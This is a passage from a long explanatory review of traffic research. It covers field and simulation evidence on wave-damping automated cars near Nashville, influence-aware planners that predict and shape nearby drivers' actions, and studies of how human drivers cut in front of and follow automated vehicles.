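| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| 6 (many waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% | 13.3% |

The fuel saving exceeded 15 per cent on two of the six recordings when nobody changed lane, but on only one when other drivers could cut in. With lane changes, the saving averaged about 8 per cent across the six recordings. On recording 6, throughput also fell by 5 per cent.

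The simulated savings also depend on how the simulated drivers behave. The team chose settings that make waves grow whenever traffic moves below 18 metres per second (65 km/h). Conventional driving models had overstated the growth of waves in the Hefei experiment. If this simulation also overstates wave growth for drivers near Nashville, it probably exaggerates the savings.

Removing the planner made little difference in simulation. On recording 6, without lane changes, the gain fell only from 20.0 to 16.9 per cent. But the simulated controller could still respond to the distance and speed of the car ahead. The controller on the 97 cars lacked both readings, so it probably depended more on the planner and its delayed data.

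### What the road data showed

Lee and colleagues do not report how much fuel the trial saved overall. They mapped fuel use by time and place on 16 and 17 November, and describe two episodes from the first day. At about 7 a.m., two cars with their controllers on weakened a traffic wave, which grew again as it passed four cars with their controllers off. Several more cars with their controllers on then weakened it again. At about 8.25 a.m., fuel use was high along a 1.5-kilometre stretch where every controller in the fleet was off. The next day, there were no such clusters of cars with their controllers off, and no similarly large areas of high fuel use.

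Wave damping would explain all of this, but so might other factors. The 8.25 episode took place partly on a hill, where fuel use was higher anyway. Traffic may also have determined whether the controllers were active. According to Hayat and colleagues, the driver of their test car could first engage its controller only above 20 mph, and a close cut-in or hard braking ahead could disengage it. If the rest of the fleet had similar limits, heavy congestion would have switched controllers off, so inactive controllers would coincide with the worst traffic even if the controllers had no effect on it.

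Two percentages for the trial have appeared since. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) lists a 12 to 16 per cent reduction in carbon dioxide in a table of earlier studies. It credits the figure to *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024), which describes how the team took its learned controllers from simulation to the road. According to the table entry, the consortium's fuel model produced the figure from field data with several controlled vehicles. Ji and colleagues give no baseline or margin of error, and they don't say which vehicles the figure covers.

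The same table shows why a single percentage needs care. It gives 35 per cent for the learned controllers in simulation, more than twice the field figure. For the ring experiment it gives 15 per cent, based on an emissions model, although loggers in the cars recorded a 42.5 per cent drop in fuel use during the best period.

The other percentage, a saving of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars, comes from the team's own 2025 summary. Most vehicles on the interstate were not close to a controlled car, so this range does not apply to the traffic as a whole.

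### One car in one lane

The clearest measurement from that week concerns a single Toyota RAV4 with a hand-designed controller. Hayat and colleagues tested it on the morning of 16 November in the second lane from the right. Unlike the 97 cars, it could respond to the distance and speed of the car ahead, and its software commanded acceleration directly.

The software calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. One moved the car towards a target speed. Another anticipated the car ahead: if that car was slowing, the software chose the gentlest braking that would still be safe if it slowed all the way to a stop. The last kept the RAV4 below a safe speed,

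$$v^{\text{safe}} = \sqrt{2b\left(g - s_0 + \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}}\right)},$$

where $g$ is the gap, $s_0$ is a reserve distance, $v_{\text{lead}}$ is the speed of the car ahead, and $b$ and $b_{\text{lead}}$ are the hardest rates at which the two cars can brake. The fraction is the distance that the car ahead would cover while stopping, so the bracket contains all the room available. The safe speed is the highest speed from which the RAV4 could stop within that room. For example, take a gap of 25 metres, a reserve of 5 metres and a car ahead moving at 10 metres per second. If both cars can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the safe speed is about 18 metres per second.

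The researchers compared the speeds of cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of the RAV4 with those of cars up to 400 metres behind it as it drove through one wave. The variance of speed was 52 per cent lower behind the RAV4. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, was about 31 per cent lower, at 3.1 metres per second instead of 4.4.

The size of the effect depends on which cars one compares:

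| Cars behind the RAV4, up to | Change in speed variance, compared with cars up to 1,400 m ahead | Change in speed variance, compared with cars up to 200 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% | −74% |
| 400 m | −52% | −70% |
| 600 m | −52% | −69% |
| 800 m | −41% | −63% |
| 1,000 m | −22% | −51% |
| 1,200 m | −11% | −44% |
| 1,400 m | +5% | −34% |

Hayat and colleagues say in their introduction that the variance was 50 per cent lower over 1.4 kilometres behind the car. Against their main baseline, the 50 per cent reduction holds only up to about 600 metres. That is still more than twice the length of the ring, and other drivers on the highway could change lanes.

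The cars ahead of the RAV4 and the cars behind it are useful to compare because they shared a lane on the same morning. But waves change as they travel, so the cars behind might have met a weaker wave even without the RAV4. As a check, the researchers looked at the far left lane, which had no automated car, and saw the oscillations continue throughout. This makes it more likely that the RAV4 caused the difference, but the evidence covers only one wave and includes no estimate of fuel use.

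The test was also only partly automated. When traffic was slow and the controller had disengaged, the driver was supposed to follow its commands by hand, with help from a researcher in the passenger seat. The test is therefore better evidence for the driving strategy than for a finished product.

### How much smoothing could save

Ji and colleagues asked how much less carbon dioxide drivers on this road would emit if they covered the same distance in the same time with less stopping and starting. They used weekday morning data from the I-24 MOTION cameras, from 17 May to 19 July 2024. After excluding holidays with light traffic and days with major disruptions, they had 40 days of data.

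The researchers analysed reconstructed journeys rather than the paths of individual vehicles. They averaged the recorded speeds over cells of 0.02 miles and 4 seconds, then calculated the path of an imaginary car that always moved at the local average speed. Starting a new imaginary car every 4 seconds produced more than 500,000 journeys, and the analysis covers only those that averaged less than 50 mph.

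For each journey, a computer then found a smoother alternative. It kept the speed as close as possible to the journey's average and penalised rough acceleration. The alternative had to start and finish at the same places, times and speeds as the original. If $x_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the original position at step $k$ and $x_k$ the smoothed one, it also had to satisfy

$$x_k^{\text{ref}} - \delta \;\le\; x_k \;\le\; x_k^{\text{ref}}.$$

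The smoothed car cannot get ahead of the original, because another vehicle would be in the way. It also cannot fall more than $\delta$ behind, because other drivers tend to cut into very long gaps. In the main results, $\delta$ is 0.1 miles, or about 161 metres. Ji and colleagues estimated the emissions of both journeys with MOVES, the US Environmental Protection Agency's emissions model.

For passenger cars, the average saving in carbon dioxide ranged from 9.80 to 14.08 per cent across the four lanes, with the larger savings in the two right-hand lanes. In MOVES, the carbon dioxide saving is equivalent to the saving in fuel. Savings in nitrogen oxides were much larger, at 29.40 to 36.03 per cent.

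The estimates for trucks are higher, at about 26 per cent for short-haul combination trucks and 32 per cent for single-unit trucks, against about 11 per cent for passenger cars. The abstract describes this as roughly twice the potential, but these figures are closer to two and a half to three times. Heavy vehicles have more to gain because they need more energy to get back up to speed. But Ji and colleagues used the same reconstructed journeys for every class of vehicle. A loaded truck probably accelerates more gently than average traffic, in which case the estimates for trucks are too high.

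A cap of 0.1 miles (161 metres) is also generous, because it limits only the extra gap beyond what the car would normally leave. At 30 mph, that allows up to 12 seconds on top of a headway that is usually 1 to 2 seconds. Most of the saving needs much less room. With a cap of 0.02 miles (32 metres), the saving is still 6 to 11 per cent across lanes, and the extra headway at 30 mph is at most about 2.4 seconds.

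These percentages are potential savings, because no car drove the smoothed journeys. A computer planned each one using information about the whole journey, including waves that a real controller would have to predict. The calculations also assumed that nobody would move into the extra gap. But each calculation covers only one vehicle, so it leaves out the fuel saved by the drivers behind, who would have a steadier car to follow. Ji and colleagues consider their estimate conservative for this reason. They may be right about the benefit to followers, but that does not make up for assuming perfect foresight and an undisturbed gap.

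The potential fuel saving also varied from day to day, from about 2.5 to 17.5 per cent, with a mean of 11.6. It was often lowest when the traffic was worst. On 6 June, an incident closed several lanes, and the slowdowns were too deep and too long for a 161-metre gap to absorb. The best days had only one or two waves per journey, and some of the saving on those days seems to have come from steadier driving between the waves rather than from damping them. A controller has to act before a jam becomes severe if it is to save much fuel.

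The benchmark also helps explain why ring-road savings do not carry over to a motorway. Ji and colleagues note that the ring had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as real traffic usually has, and that all the cars stayed below 30 mph. Drivers on the ring stopped and started far more often per mile, so a controller had much more waste to remove.

The field figure of 12 to 16 per cent and the potential reduction come from different years and different emissions models, so they need not match. Still, it would be strange if a fleet making up 1 to 3 per cent of traffic, with its controllers often off, had cut the emissions of all traffic by as much as near-perfect smoothing of every journey would. The field figure makes more sense if it describes vehicles close to the controlled cars.

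### Judging a claimed benefit

A reported 15 per cent cut in fuel use from automated cars is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers compared. They might have used the same road on days without controlled cars, but differences in weather and demand can distort that comparison. They might have used vehicles further away on the same day, but differences between lanes or stages of a traffic wave can distort the result. Or they might have used a simulation without any control, whose accuracy depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

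The total fuel saving depends on how many cars benefit. Suppose each controlled car cuts fuel use by 15 per cent, but only for cars in its lane within 600 metres behind it. At 30 cars per kilometre, that is 18 cars. If one vehicle in 100 is controlled, 18 per cent of the traffic benefits, and the saving across all vehicles is 2.7 per cent. If three in 100 are controlled, the saving is about 8 per cent, provided that they are far enough apart for their effects not to overlap. If the controllers are on for only 38 per cent of the time, as on the Wednesday of the trial, these savings fall to about 1 and 3 per cent.

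A few days of data cannot show whether control produces a saving on a road like Interstate 24, where the potential for smoothing varied by 15 percentage points between days in 2024. An apparent saving of 5 per cent between one Wednesday and the next could easily be due to a difference in the traffic waves. Researchers would need to compare many days with and without control, preferably assigned at random, and report how much the results varied.

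Even a real saving per kilometre can disappear if people drive more. When a road becomes smoother or less tiring to use, some people make extra trips, or switch to it from other routes, other times of day or public transport. Economists call this induced demand. If fuel use per kilometre falls by a fraction $s$ and total distance rises by a fraction $g$, total fuel use changes by a factor of

$$(1-s)(1+g).$$

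The saving is gone once $g$ reaches $s/(1-s)$. A 13.6 per cent increase in driving cancels a 12 per cent saving, and an increase of only 2.8 per cent cancels the 2.7 per cent saving in the example.

The Nashville research could not have detected this. Ji and colleagues kept the number of journeys and the travel times fixed, and commuters had no time to change their habits during a five-day trial that most of them probably didn't know about. Detecting it would require counting traffic for months or years after wave damping became routine, on the road and on the routes people might leave to use it.

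## Planners that set out to change a particular driver's actions

An influence-aware planner is software that singles out a particular driver, which the wave-damping cars near Nashville did not do. It predicts how that driver will respond to each action the car could take, and uses those predictions to choose what the car does. The car that edged over the line so that the driver alongside would brake had this kind of planner.

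*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method that later researchers have built on. Automated cars traditionally predict where other vehicles will go and plan to stay out of their way, which the paper criticises as defensive and hard for other drivers to read. In dense traffic, a car that waits for a long enough gap may wait a very long time, whereas a human driver edges over and expects somebody to make room.

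### Predicting the response, then choosing the plan

Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in detail. The planner first needs a driver model, a formula that predicts what a driver will do. Sadigh assumes that drivers approximately maximise their own objective function, a weighted sum of features such as speed, distance from other cars and distance from the edge of the road.

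The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from behaviour. Someone drives in a simulator, and an algorithm looks for the weights under which that driving scores well compared with the alternatives. If the person always leaves other cars plenty of room, the weight on distance from other cars is high.

Let $x_0$ be the present positions and speeds of the two cars, $u_A$ a plan for the automated car and $u_H$ a sequence of actions by the driver. Each plan covers a short period ahead. If $R_H$ is the driver's learned objective function, the predicted response to a plan is

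$$u_H^*(x_0, u_A) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_A, u_H).$$

The planner then chooses the plan that scores best on the car's own objective function, $R_A$, once the driver has responded:

$$u_A^* = \arg\max_{u_A} R_A\big(x_0,\, u_A,\, u_H^*(x_0, u_A)\big).$$

This is a nested optimisation. The software cannot score a plan until it has solved the driver's problem for that plan.

A much simplified example shows how it works. A driver is following an automated car, and the planner has to choose the car's speed, $v_A$. The driver would like to do 30 metres per second but also wants to match the car ahead:

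$$R_H = -(v_H - 30)^2 - 3(v_H - v_A)^2.$$

The driver's best speed is then $v_H = (30 + 3v_A)/4$. The automated car also does best at 30 metres per second, but its designer wants the driver to slow down, and so deducts 16 points for every metre per second of the driver's speed:

$$R_A = -(v_A - 30)^2 - 16\,v_H.$$

| Car's speed (m/s) | Driver's predicted speed (m/s) | Car's score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | −480 |
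| 26 | 27 | −448 |
| 24 | 25.5 | −444 |
| 22 | 24 | −448 |

The planner picks 24 metres per second. A planner that predicted the driver would go 30 regardless of its own speed would stay at 30, because slowing down would lose points for no benefit.

A real planner has to choose steering and acceleration at every step, which gives far too many plans to list. Sadigh's software starts from one plan and keeps adjusting it in whatever direction raises the score. To find that direction, it has to know how the driver's response shifts when the plan changes slightly. At the driver's best response, no small change in $u_H$ can raise $R_H$, so the derivative of $R_H$ with respect to $u_H$ is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

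$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_A} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\, \partial u_A}.$$

In the example, the two second derivatives are −8 and 6, so the answer is 0.75. The driver slows by 0.75 metres per second for every metre per second that the car slows. With this shortcut, the planner runs in close to real time.

Each driver tries to anticipate the other, which makes the encounter a game. Sadigh gives two reasons for not solving the full game: no known method can do so when the choices are continuous, and people do not solve games when they drive. The planner instead assumes a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, in which the car commits to a plan first and the driver responds as if they could see it.

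Drivers cannot see the car's plan, but Sadigh argues that over a short enough period they can guess it from how the car is moving. The car also carries out only the first step before planning again, so it can correct itself if the driver does something unexpected. But the model does not account for a driver who speeds up to close the gap because they expect the automated car to give way. Sadigh concedes that the model would not work well in adversarial situations.

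### Ten people in a driving simulator

Sadigh tested the planner on ten licensed drivers with at least two years' experience. They drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control runs, the automated car's objective rewarded only speed and avoiding collisions. In the other runs, Sadigh added a reward for getting the participant to take a particular action.

| Aim | Added to the car's objective | What the automated car did | What participants did, compared with the control runs |
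|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the driver | A penalty on the square of the driver's speed | Merged in front of the driver | Drove more slowly (p < 0.0001) |
| Move the driver to one side | A reward for the driver's position to the left, or to the right | Blocked two lanes | Moved further left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001) |
| Let the driver cross a junction first | A term favouring that outcome | Backed up slightly | Went first more often (p < 0.0001) |

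The p-values give the probability of a difference at least this large if the added term had no effect. They leave little doubt that the planner changed what these people did, but they do not measure how large the changes were. They are also weak evidence about drivers in general, because they come from many runs by the same ten people. Participants responded in the intended direction, but not exactly as the model predicted.

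Sadigh specified only the result, and the software worked out the manoeuvres, finding that blocking two lanes would send a driver into the third. The abstract of the 2016 paper also reports that the car merges in front of a driver simply to reach its own goal faster. In that case, its objective need not include any term about the driver. Anyone approving a car therefore cannot rule out targeted influence by checking its objective function for terms about other people. They also need to know whether the planner predicts how people will respond to the car.

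*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview by Sadigh, describes the resulting manoeuvres as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. The ten-person study is not evidence that they are safer. It measured whether people slowed down, moved over or went first, and a driver who brakes because a car has cut in is not obviously safer than one who carries on undisturbed.

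### Probing a driver before acting

The study used one set of weights for every driver, but some drivers never brake to let a car in, and others are looking at their phones. Software can learn something about a driver from how the car moves. For *Identifying Driver Behaviors using Trajectory Features for Vehicle Navigation* (2018), Cheung, Bera and colleagues asked 100 people to rate drivers in videos reconstructed from freeway recordings. They used the ratings to link features of a car's path, such as drifting within its lane, to traits such as aggressiveness or carefulness. Their simulated car used the results to keep away from dangerous drivers.

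Watching has its limits, because an attentive driver and a distracted one may look the same until something happens in front of them. Sadigh's solution was to make something happen. The software keeps a set of probabilities, $b$, for the different types of driver, and the planner's score includes a reward for becoming more certain:

$$R_A + \lambda\big[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets how much the designer values information relative to the car's other aims.

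Suppose the software starts with an estimate of 50 per cent that the driver alongside is attentive. The car edges towards the driver's lane. An attentive driver would brake nine times in ten, and a distracted one twice in ten. If the driver brakes, the estimate rises to 82 per cent, and if they do not, it falls to 11 per cent. Had the car stayed in the middle of its lane, both types of driver would probably have carried on as before, and the estimate would have barely changed.

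*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combines this kind of probing with the original planner. Sadigh's thesis describes a test of it on eight people aged 21 to 26, again in a simulator. They either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone while the automated car edged into their lane, braked in front of them or crept forward at a junction. Across runs with and without probing, the software's estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive averaged 66 per cent for attentive drivers and 34 per cent for distracted ones. Probing made the estimates more accurate for both groups.

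The drivers the software most needs to identify are also the least able to cope with a car that moves towards them. When a participant was distracted, the car usually retreated or braked less. But Sadigh also found that the car's ordinary objective did not keep it safe enough. The simulated car sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle or even collided with it.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) uses information from probing to decide which drivers to influence. In its main simulation, a driver who prefers to travel at 25 metres per second is stuck behind an automated car travelling at 20. Software that only observes the driver estimates their preferred speed at about 20, even though the automated car is holding them back. The probing version alternates five seconds of observation with five seconds of actions chosen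 to test its current estimate. After 50 seconds, its best estimate of the driver's preferred speed was 23.56 metres per second, compared with 19.86 for observation alone.

The simulated driver wanted to travel at 25 metres per second, above the threshold of 23 that Wang and colleagues had set for intervening. The automated car therefore drove to the widest gap in the faster lane and braked to block the driver, who moved into the gap and ended up travelling 20 per cent faster. The result assumes that drivers stay in their lane until something blocks them, but a real driver might well have overtaken during the 50 seconds of probing. The simulated driver also follows a standard car-following formula, so they always notice when the car in front brakes.

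In a second simulation, both cars are in a lane that is about to end. The automated car probes to find out how much space the other driver likes to keep. It then moves over first and slows down to open a gap of that size. The car estimated the driver's preferred gap at 48 metres when it probed and 109 metres when it only watched. The average gap on a Californian freeway at that speed is about 42 metres. Because probing let the car open a smaller gap, the surrounding traffic accelerated and braked 38 per cent less. Wang and colleagues did not test either manoeuvre on people.

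### Moving drivers between lanes to raise capacity

Each of these planners deals with one driver at a time, so neither does much for traffic as a whole. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) uses Sadigh's method to rearrange a whole road. Automated cars can follow one another closely only if no human-driven car separates them. The paper's automated cars therefore get human drivers to move out of the way, then form platoons, which are lines of closely spaced vehicles.

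Their realistic example has vehicles 4 metres long. An automated car keeps 11 metres behind another automated car, and every other following distance is 30 metres. Let $\alpha$ be the penetration rate. If the order of the cars is random, a car and the one ahead of it are both automated with probability $\alpha^2$, so the average length of road per car is

$$34 - 19\alpha^2 \text{ metres}.$$

If all the automated cars drive in one platoon, nearly all of them get the shorter distance, and the average becomes

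$$34 - 19\alpha \text{ metres}.$$

With half the cars automated, these formulas give 29.25 and 24.5 metres. A kilometre of lane then holds about 41 cars instead of 34, an increase of 19 per cent. No penetration rate gives more than about 20 per cent with these distances. At a penetration rate of 5 per cent, which is higher than in the Nashville trial, the gain is less than 3 per cent. Lazar and colleagues also prove that the gain over a random order cannot exceed a factor of two, whatever the distances, and reaching that limit would require cars of zero length driving bumper to bumper.

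A modest increase in capacity can save a lot of time. In a standard formula, the delay from congestion rises with the fourth power of the ratio of traffic to capacity, so raising capacity by 20 per cent cuts that delay by about half if the extra room does not attract more traffic.

The rearrangement has three phases. First, automated cars move to their assigned lanes, relying on human drivers to slow down and let them in. Next, if an automated car in a lane meant only for automated cars has a human driver behind it, it slows down until that driver leaves the lane. Finally, automated cars in the remaining mixed lane swap places until they are next to each other.

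Lazar and colleagues simulated this with 20 vehicles on a two-lane road. Capacity was generally between that of random order and ideal order, and closer to the ideal when few of the cars were automated. To keep the calculations manageable, each automated car's planner modeled its influence on only one driver and treated everyone else's actions as fixed. Even so, the simulation needed a computing cluster.

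The capacity figures describe the road after the rearrangement and leave out the effects of rearranging the cars. Each driver changes lane because a car in front has slowed down, sometimes sharply. A fleet that brakes repeatedly to clear a lane could therefore create the waves that wave-damping cars are meant to remove. A simulation of 20 cars for 200 time steps is too small to show whether this would happen. Lazar and colleagues also stress that the simulated drivers, though based on objectives learned from people, were not real people, and that differences between people could greatly affect the results.

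### Influence written as a constraint

In Sadigh's method, influence is one term in a score, so the planner may give it up if it costs too much elsewhere. Chari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, make it a requirement instead. The designer writes the desired behaviour as a function $\psi$ that is zero or more when the driver complies. To hold a driver to 25 metres per second, for example,

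$$\psi = 25 - v_H.$$

If the driver is doing 30, $\psi$ is −5. The software does not demand immediate compliance. It uses a control barrier function, a mathematical tool that requires steady movement towards the target:

$$\dot\psi + p\,\psi \ge 0,$$

where $\dot\psi$ is the rate of change of $\psi$ and $p$ sets the pace. With $p = 0.1$ per second, the driver has to lose speed at 0.5 metres per second squared at first, and is less than 2 metres per second over the target after ten seconds.

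The software can't control the driver's pedals, so it needs a driver model here too. Chari and colleagues use a formula that gives the driver's acceleration from the driver's speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. The software uses this formula to convert the requirement on the driver into a requirement on the automated car's acceleration, then chooses the gentlest acceleration that meets it. The method can handle several requirements and several cars at once. In one simulation, two automated cars in neighbouring lanes create a space and get a driver to merge into it.

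Chari and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials on each of two problems. In the first, automated cars on a three-lane road sorted drivers into lanes by preferred speed. Average speed was significantly higher after two minutes than at the start. But they did not compare this with the same traffic left alone, and once the sorting was finished, each automated car also adopted the preferred speed of the fastest driver in its lane. Part of the increase may therefore have come from traffic speeding up on its own over the two minutes and from the automated cars driving faster.

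In the second problem, an aggressive driver follows too closely, and the automated car ahead tries to make them drop back and drive more smoothly. The driver's acceleration changed less abruptly when the automated car did this than when it drove normally. This is a better comparison than the one used for the first problem.

The paper argues that control barrier functions offer safety guarantees that game-based methods lack. But "safe" in this mathematics means that the driver is doing what the designer wants, not that there are no collisions. The guarantee also holds only for a driver who behaves as the formula predicts. Chari and colleagues assume that the software knows each driver's parameters, though they add some random variation in the trials, and that some acceleration always meets all the requirements. They tested the method only in simulation.

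### When the driver does not brake

Suppose a planner is deciding whether to merge ahead of a driver. Merging scores +3 if the driver brakes and −50 if the driver does not, while waiting scores 0. If $q$ is the probability that the driver does not brake, the expected score for merging is

$$3(1 - q) - 50q = 3 - 53q.$$

Merging has a positive expected score only if $q$ is below 3/53, or about 5.7 per cent. If the driver model's estimate of $q$ is 2 per cent, the expected score is +1.94 and the car merges. But if $q$ is actually 10 per cent, the expected score is −2.3 and the car should have waited.

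An ordinary planner that overestimates how readily people brake may have to slow down when a driver doesn't brake as predicted. An influence-aware planner that makes the same error pulls into a space that will be big enough only if the driver brakes. It also compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted response, so it tends to favour situations in which its model overestimates how well the driver will respond.

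Another weakness of Sadigh's original planner is that it predicts a single best response and assigns no probability to any other. If the model predicts that the driver will brake, the planner in effect sets $q$ to zero, so it would merge even if four drivers in ten failed to brake. Sadigh calls planning with probabilities an important next step.

Probabilities do not help a planner much if they describe the average driver. If nine drivers in ten are attentive and fail to brake 1 per cent of the time, while the tenth is distracted and fails 40 per cent of the time, the average failure rate is 4.9 per cent, low enough for the planner to merge in front of everybody. But its expected score for merging in front of a distracted driver is −18.2. The need to tell distracted drivers from attentive ones is the best argument for probing, as long as the car can probe without endangering the distracted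 driver.

Small errors in the learned objective can also reverse the decision. Sadigh's probing method assumes that people choose lower-scoring actions exponentially less often. If braking scores $D$ points more than not braking on the driver's own objective, then

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{D}}.$$

Merging is worthwhile when $D = 3$, where $q$ is 4.7 per cent, but not when $D = 2.5$, where $q$ is 7.6 per cent. The decision can therefore depend on a half-point difference in $D$, which nobody can observe directly.

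Sadigh developed a way to search for errors in a driver's learned objective that would lead to a collision. Suppose the learned objective never differs from the driver's true one by more than $\delta$. The model may then overrate the predicted action by up to $\delta$ and underrate another by up to $\delta$, so the driver could choose any action that the model scores within $2\delta$ of the best. The software searches those actions for the one that is worst for the automated car.

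In a simulated lane change, the car's plan remained safe until the error $\delta$ reached 0.11. At a junction, the limit was 0.025, and the two cars collided at 0.05. To estimate how large the error might be, Sadigh asked a person to make 100 comparisons between pairs of manoeuvres, and arrived at a $\delta$ of 0.1. At that value, the lane-change plan is just within its limit and the junction plan fails. Sadigh gives the confidence level as 0.74, which is low for a safety limit. People may also drive differently from how they say they would like to.

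Some errors are much less serious. In *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022) simulated a planner that treats every driver as neither aggressive nor cautious. It may come too close to an aggressive driver, or it and a cautious driver may each briefly wait for the other to go. The largest error in the closest distance between the cars was about 4 centimetres, or 10 per cent. The study's 27 participants watched clips of simulated driving rather than driving alongside the planner.

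The penalty of −50 is also too small if it stands for a collision, because the planner would then allow almost one collision for every 18 merges, which no road authority would accept. With a penalty of −50,000, the limit on $q$ drops to about 0.006 per cent, or one merge in 17,000. It is very hard to show that a driver model is that reliable. To be 95 per cent confident that $q$ is below 5.7 per cent, a tester would have to see 52 drivers in a row brake. The stricter limit would require about 50,000. Simulator studies of eight or ten people can show that influence works, but they are too small to show that it fails rarely enough.

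A designer can reduce the danger by letting the car begin a merge only while it can still pull back. If the car then loses 1 point instead of 50 when a driver does not brake, the expected score is $3 - 4q$, and trying is worthwhile as long as $q$ is below 75 per cent. The car no longer needs an accurate driver model to avoid a collision, provided that it can pull back in time. But the scoring now favours attempting merges even when drivers will probably refuse, and their alarm when a car starts moving into their lane does not lower the score unless the designer adds a penalty for disturbing them.

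## How surrounding drivers react and who bears the cost

Drivers seem to leave less room when moving in front of an automated car than in front of an ordinary one. It is less certain whether they also follow it more closely. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) point out in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* that most simulations assume people drive near automated cars just as they drive near any others. If that assumption is wrong, a wave-damping car may lose the gap it needs, and an influence-aware planner may wrongly predict who will brake.

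### Cutting in front

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, studied sensor recordings from cars run by Waymo, a driverless-taxi company. They found 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap between the car that cut in and the car behind it was 7.58 metres when the car behind was a Waymo and 9.57 metres when it was human-driven. Waymo cars were generally travelling faster, but the difference remained when the researchers compared only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. At 50 km/h, a car covers 7.5 metres in just over half a second.

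The danger is smaller than this suggests. Of the cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars, 9.1 per cent left a gap of less than 5 metres, compared with 14.4 per cent of other cut-ins. The driver cutting in was also usually going faster than the Waymo car, by a median of 6.9 km/h. When the car in front is faster, the gap grows unless its driver then brakes, although Alhuraish and colleagues call this difference a higher closing speed.

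Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives a median of 12.10 metres for the smallest distance during the whole lane change, which is impossible if the median on entry was 7.58 metres. The 2-metre difference is therefore best read as indicating only the direction of the effect. The totals also don't show how often people cut in front of each kind of car, because every recording contains one Waymo car and many human-driven ones.

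These recordings can't separate how a car looks from how it drives, but a Dutch field test could. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) had one professional driver take the same Toyota Prius past 18 participants, both as an ordinary car and with a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker. When the car was made to look automated, the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel. The driver aimed for the same speeds in both conditions.

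The participants, all men, first waited beside the road and lowered a hand at the last moment when they would still have pulled out ahead of the Prius. They accepted significantly smaller gaps when the car looked automated, but they never actually pulled out, so choosing a small gap carried no risk. They later overtook the car for real, and they also left less room when moving back in if it looked automated.

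The drivers did not change their following headway. Soni and colleagues suggest this is because a driver who moves in front of a car leaves that car to keep a safe distance, whereas a driver who follows must keep it themselves. If so, people rely on an automated car's caution only when that car is responsible for keeping the distance. This explanation also fits the Waymo recordings, although Waymo cars may simply leave more space for people to move into.

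Cut-ins are a problem for a wave-damping car because it has to slow down to reopen its gap each time another driver moves into it. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the Waymo cars slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h for the human-driven cars. The drivers behind then have to slow down as well.

Drivers behind a car that cuts in also lose a place in the queue. In a lane carrying 1,800 cars an hour, this delays each of them by about 2 seconds. Drivers who were behind the car in its original lane arrive about 2 seconds sooner.

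### Following behind

Several studies of road recordings have found shorter headways behind automated cars. Reddy and colleagues cite an analysis of Waymo data by Wen, Cui and Jian (2022), which found an average headway of 2.23 seconds behind a Waymo car and 2.38 seconds behind a human-driven one. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* reports that headways behind automated cars were both shorter and less varied. It used two separate datasets, one of them from automated cars that Lyft was testing, so differences between the datasets may explain some of the effect.

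Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, used the Lyft data to ask whether drivers need to have changed their habits at all. They tested three other explanations:

- The recordings may have caught people following automated cars in different traffic conditions, such as steadier flow.
- Automated cars may vary their speed less, so that the driver behind needs less room in reserve.
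- Automated cars may have a different style of driving, for example in how they accelerate.

All three contributed to the shorter headways. The first is a flaw that a better comparison would remove. The other two are real effects of the automated car, even if the driver behind hasn't changed habits. Anyone assessing road safety should count both, because the driver has lost the same amount of room whatever the reason.

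A change in the mix of vehicles can also look like a change in behaviour. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 people in a driving simulator and varied the share of automated trucks from 20 to 80 per cent. As the share rose, people spent less of their following time at headways below 1.5 seconds, down from 28.5 to 18.1 per cent. But they kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars throughout, and the proportion of following time they spent behind a truck rose from 8 to 48 per cent, so the fall in short headways does not show that the trucks made them more cautious.

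The size of the difference follows from these figures. Suppose drivers spend a fraction $c$ of their time behind cars, and a fraction $t$ of their time behind trucks, at headways below 1.5 seconds. If their habits never change,

$$0.92c + 0.08t = 0.285, \qquad 0.52c + 0.48t = 0.181.$$

The solution is about 31 per cent behind cars and 5 per cent behind trucks, so the average can fall by 10 percentage points without anyone driving differently. The result may not hold for real trucks, since Chen and colleagues cite road studies in which people followed trucks more closely than cars.

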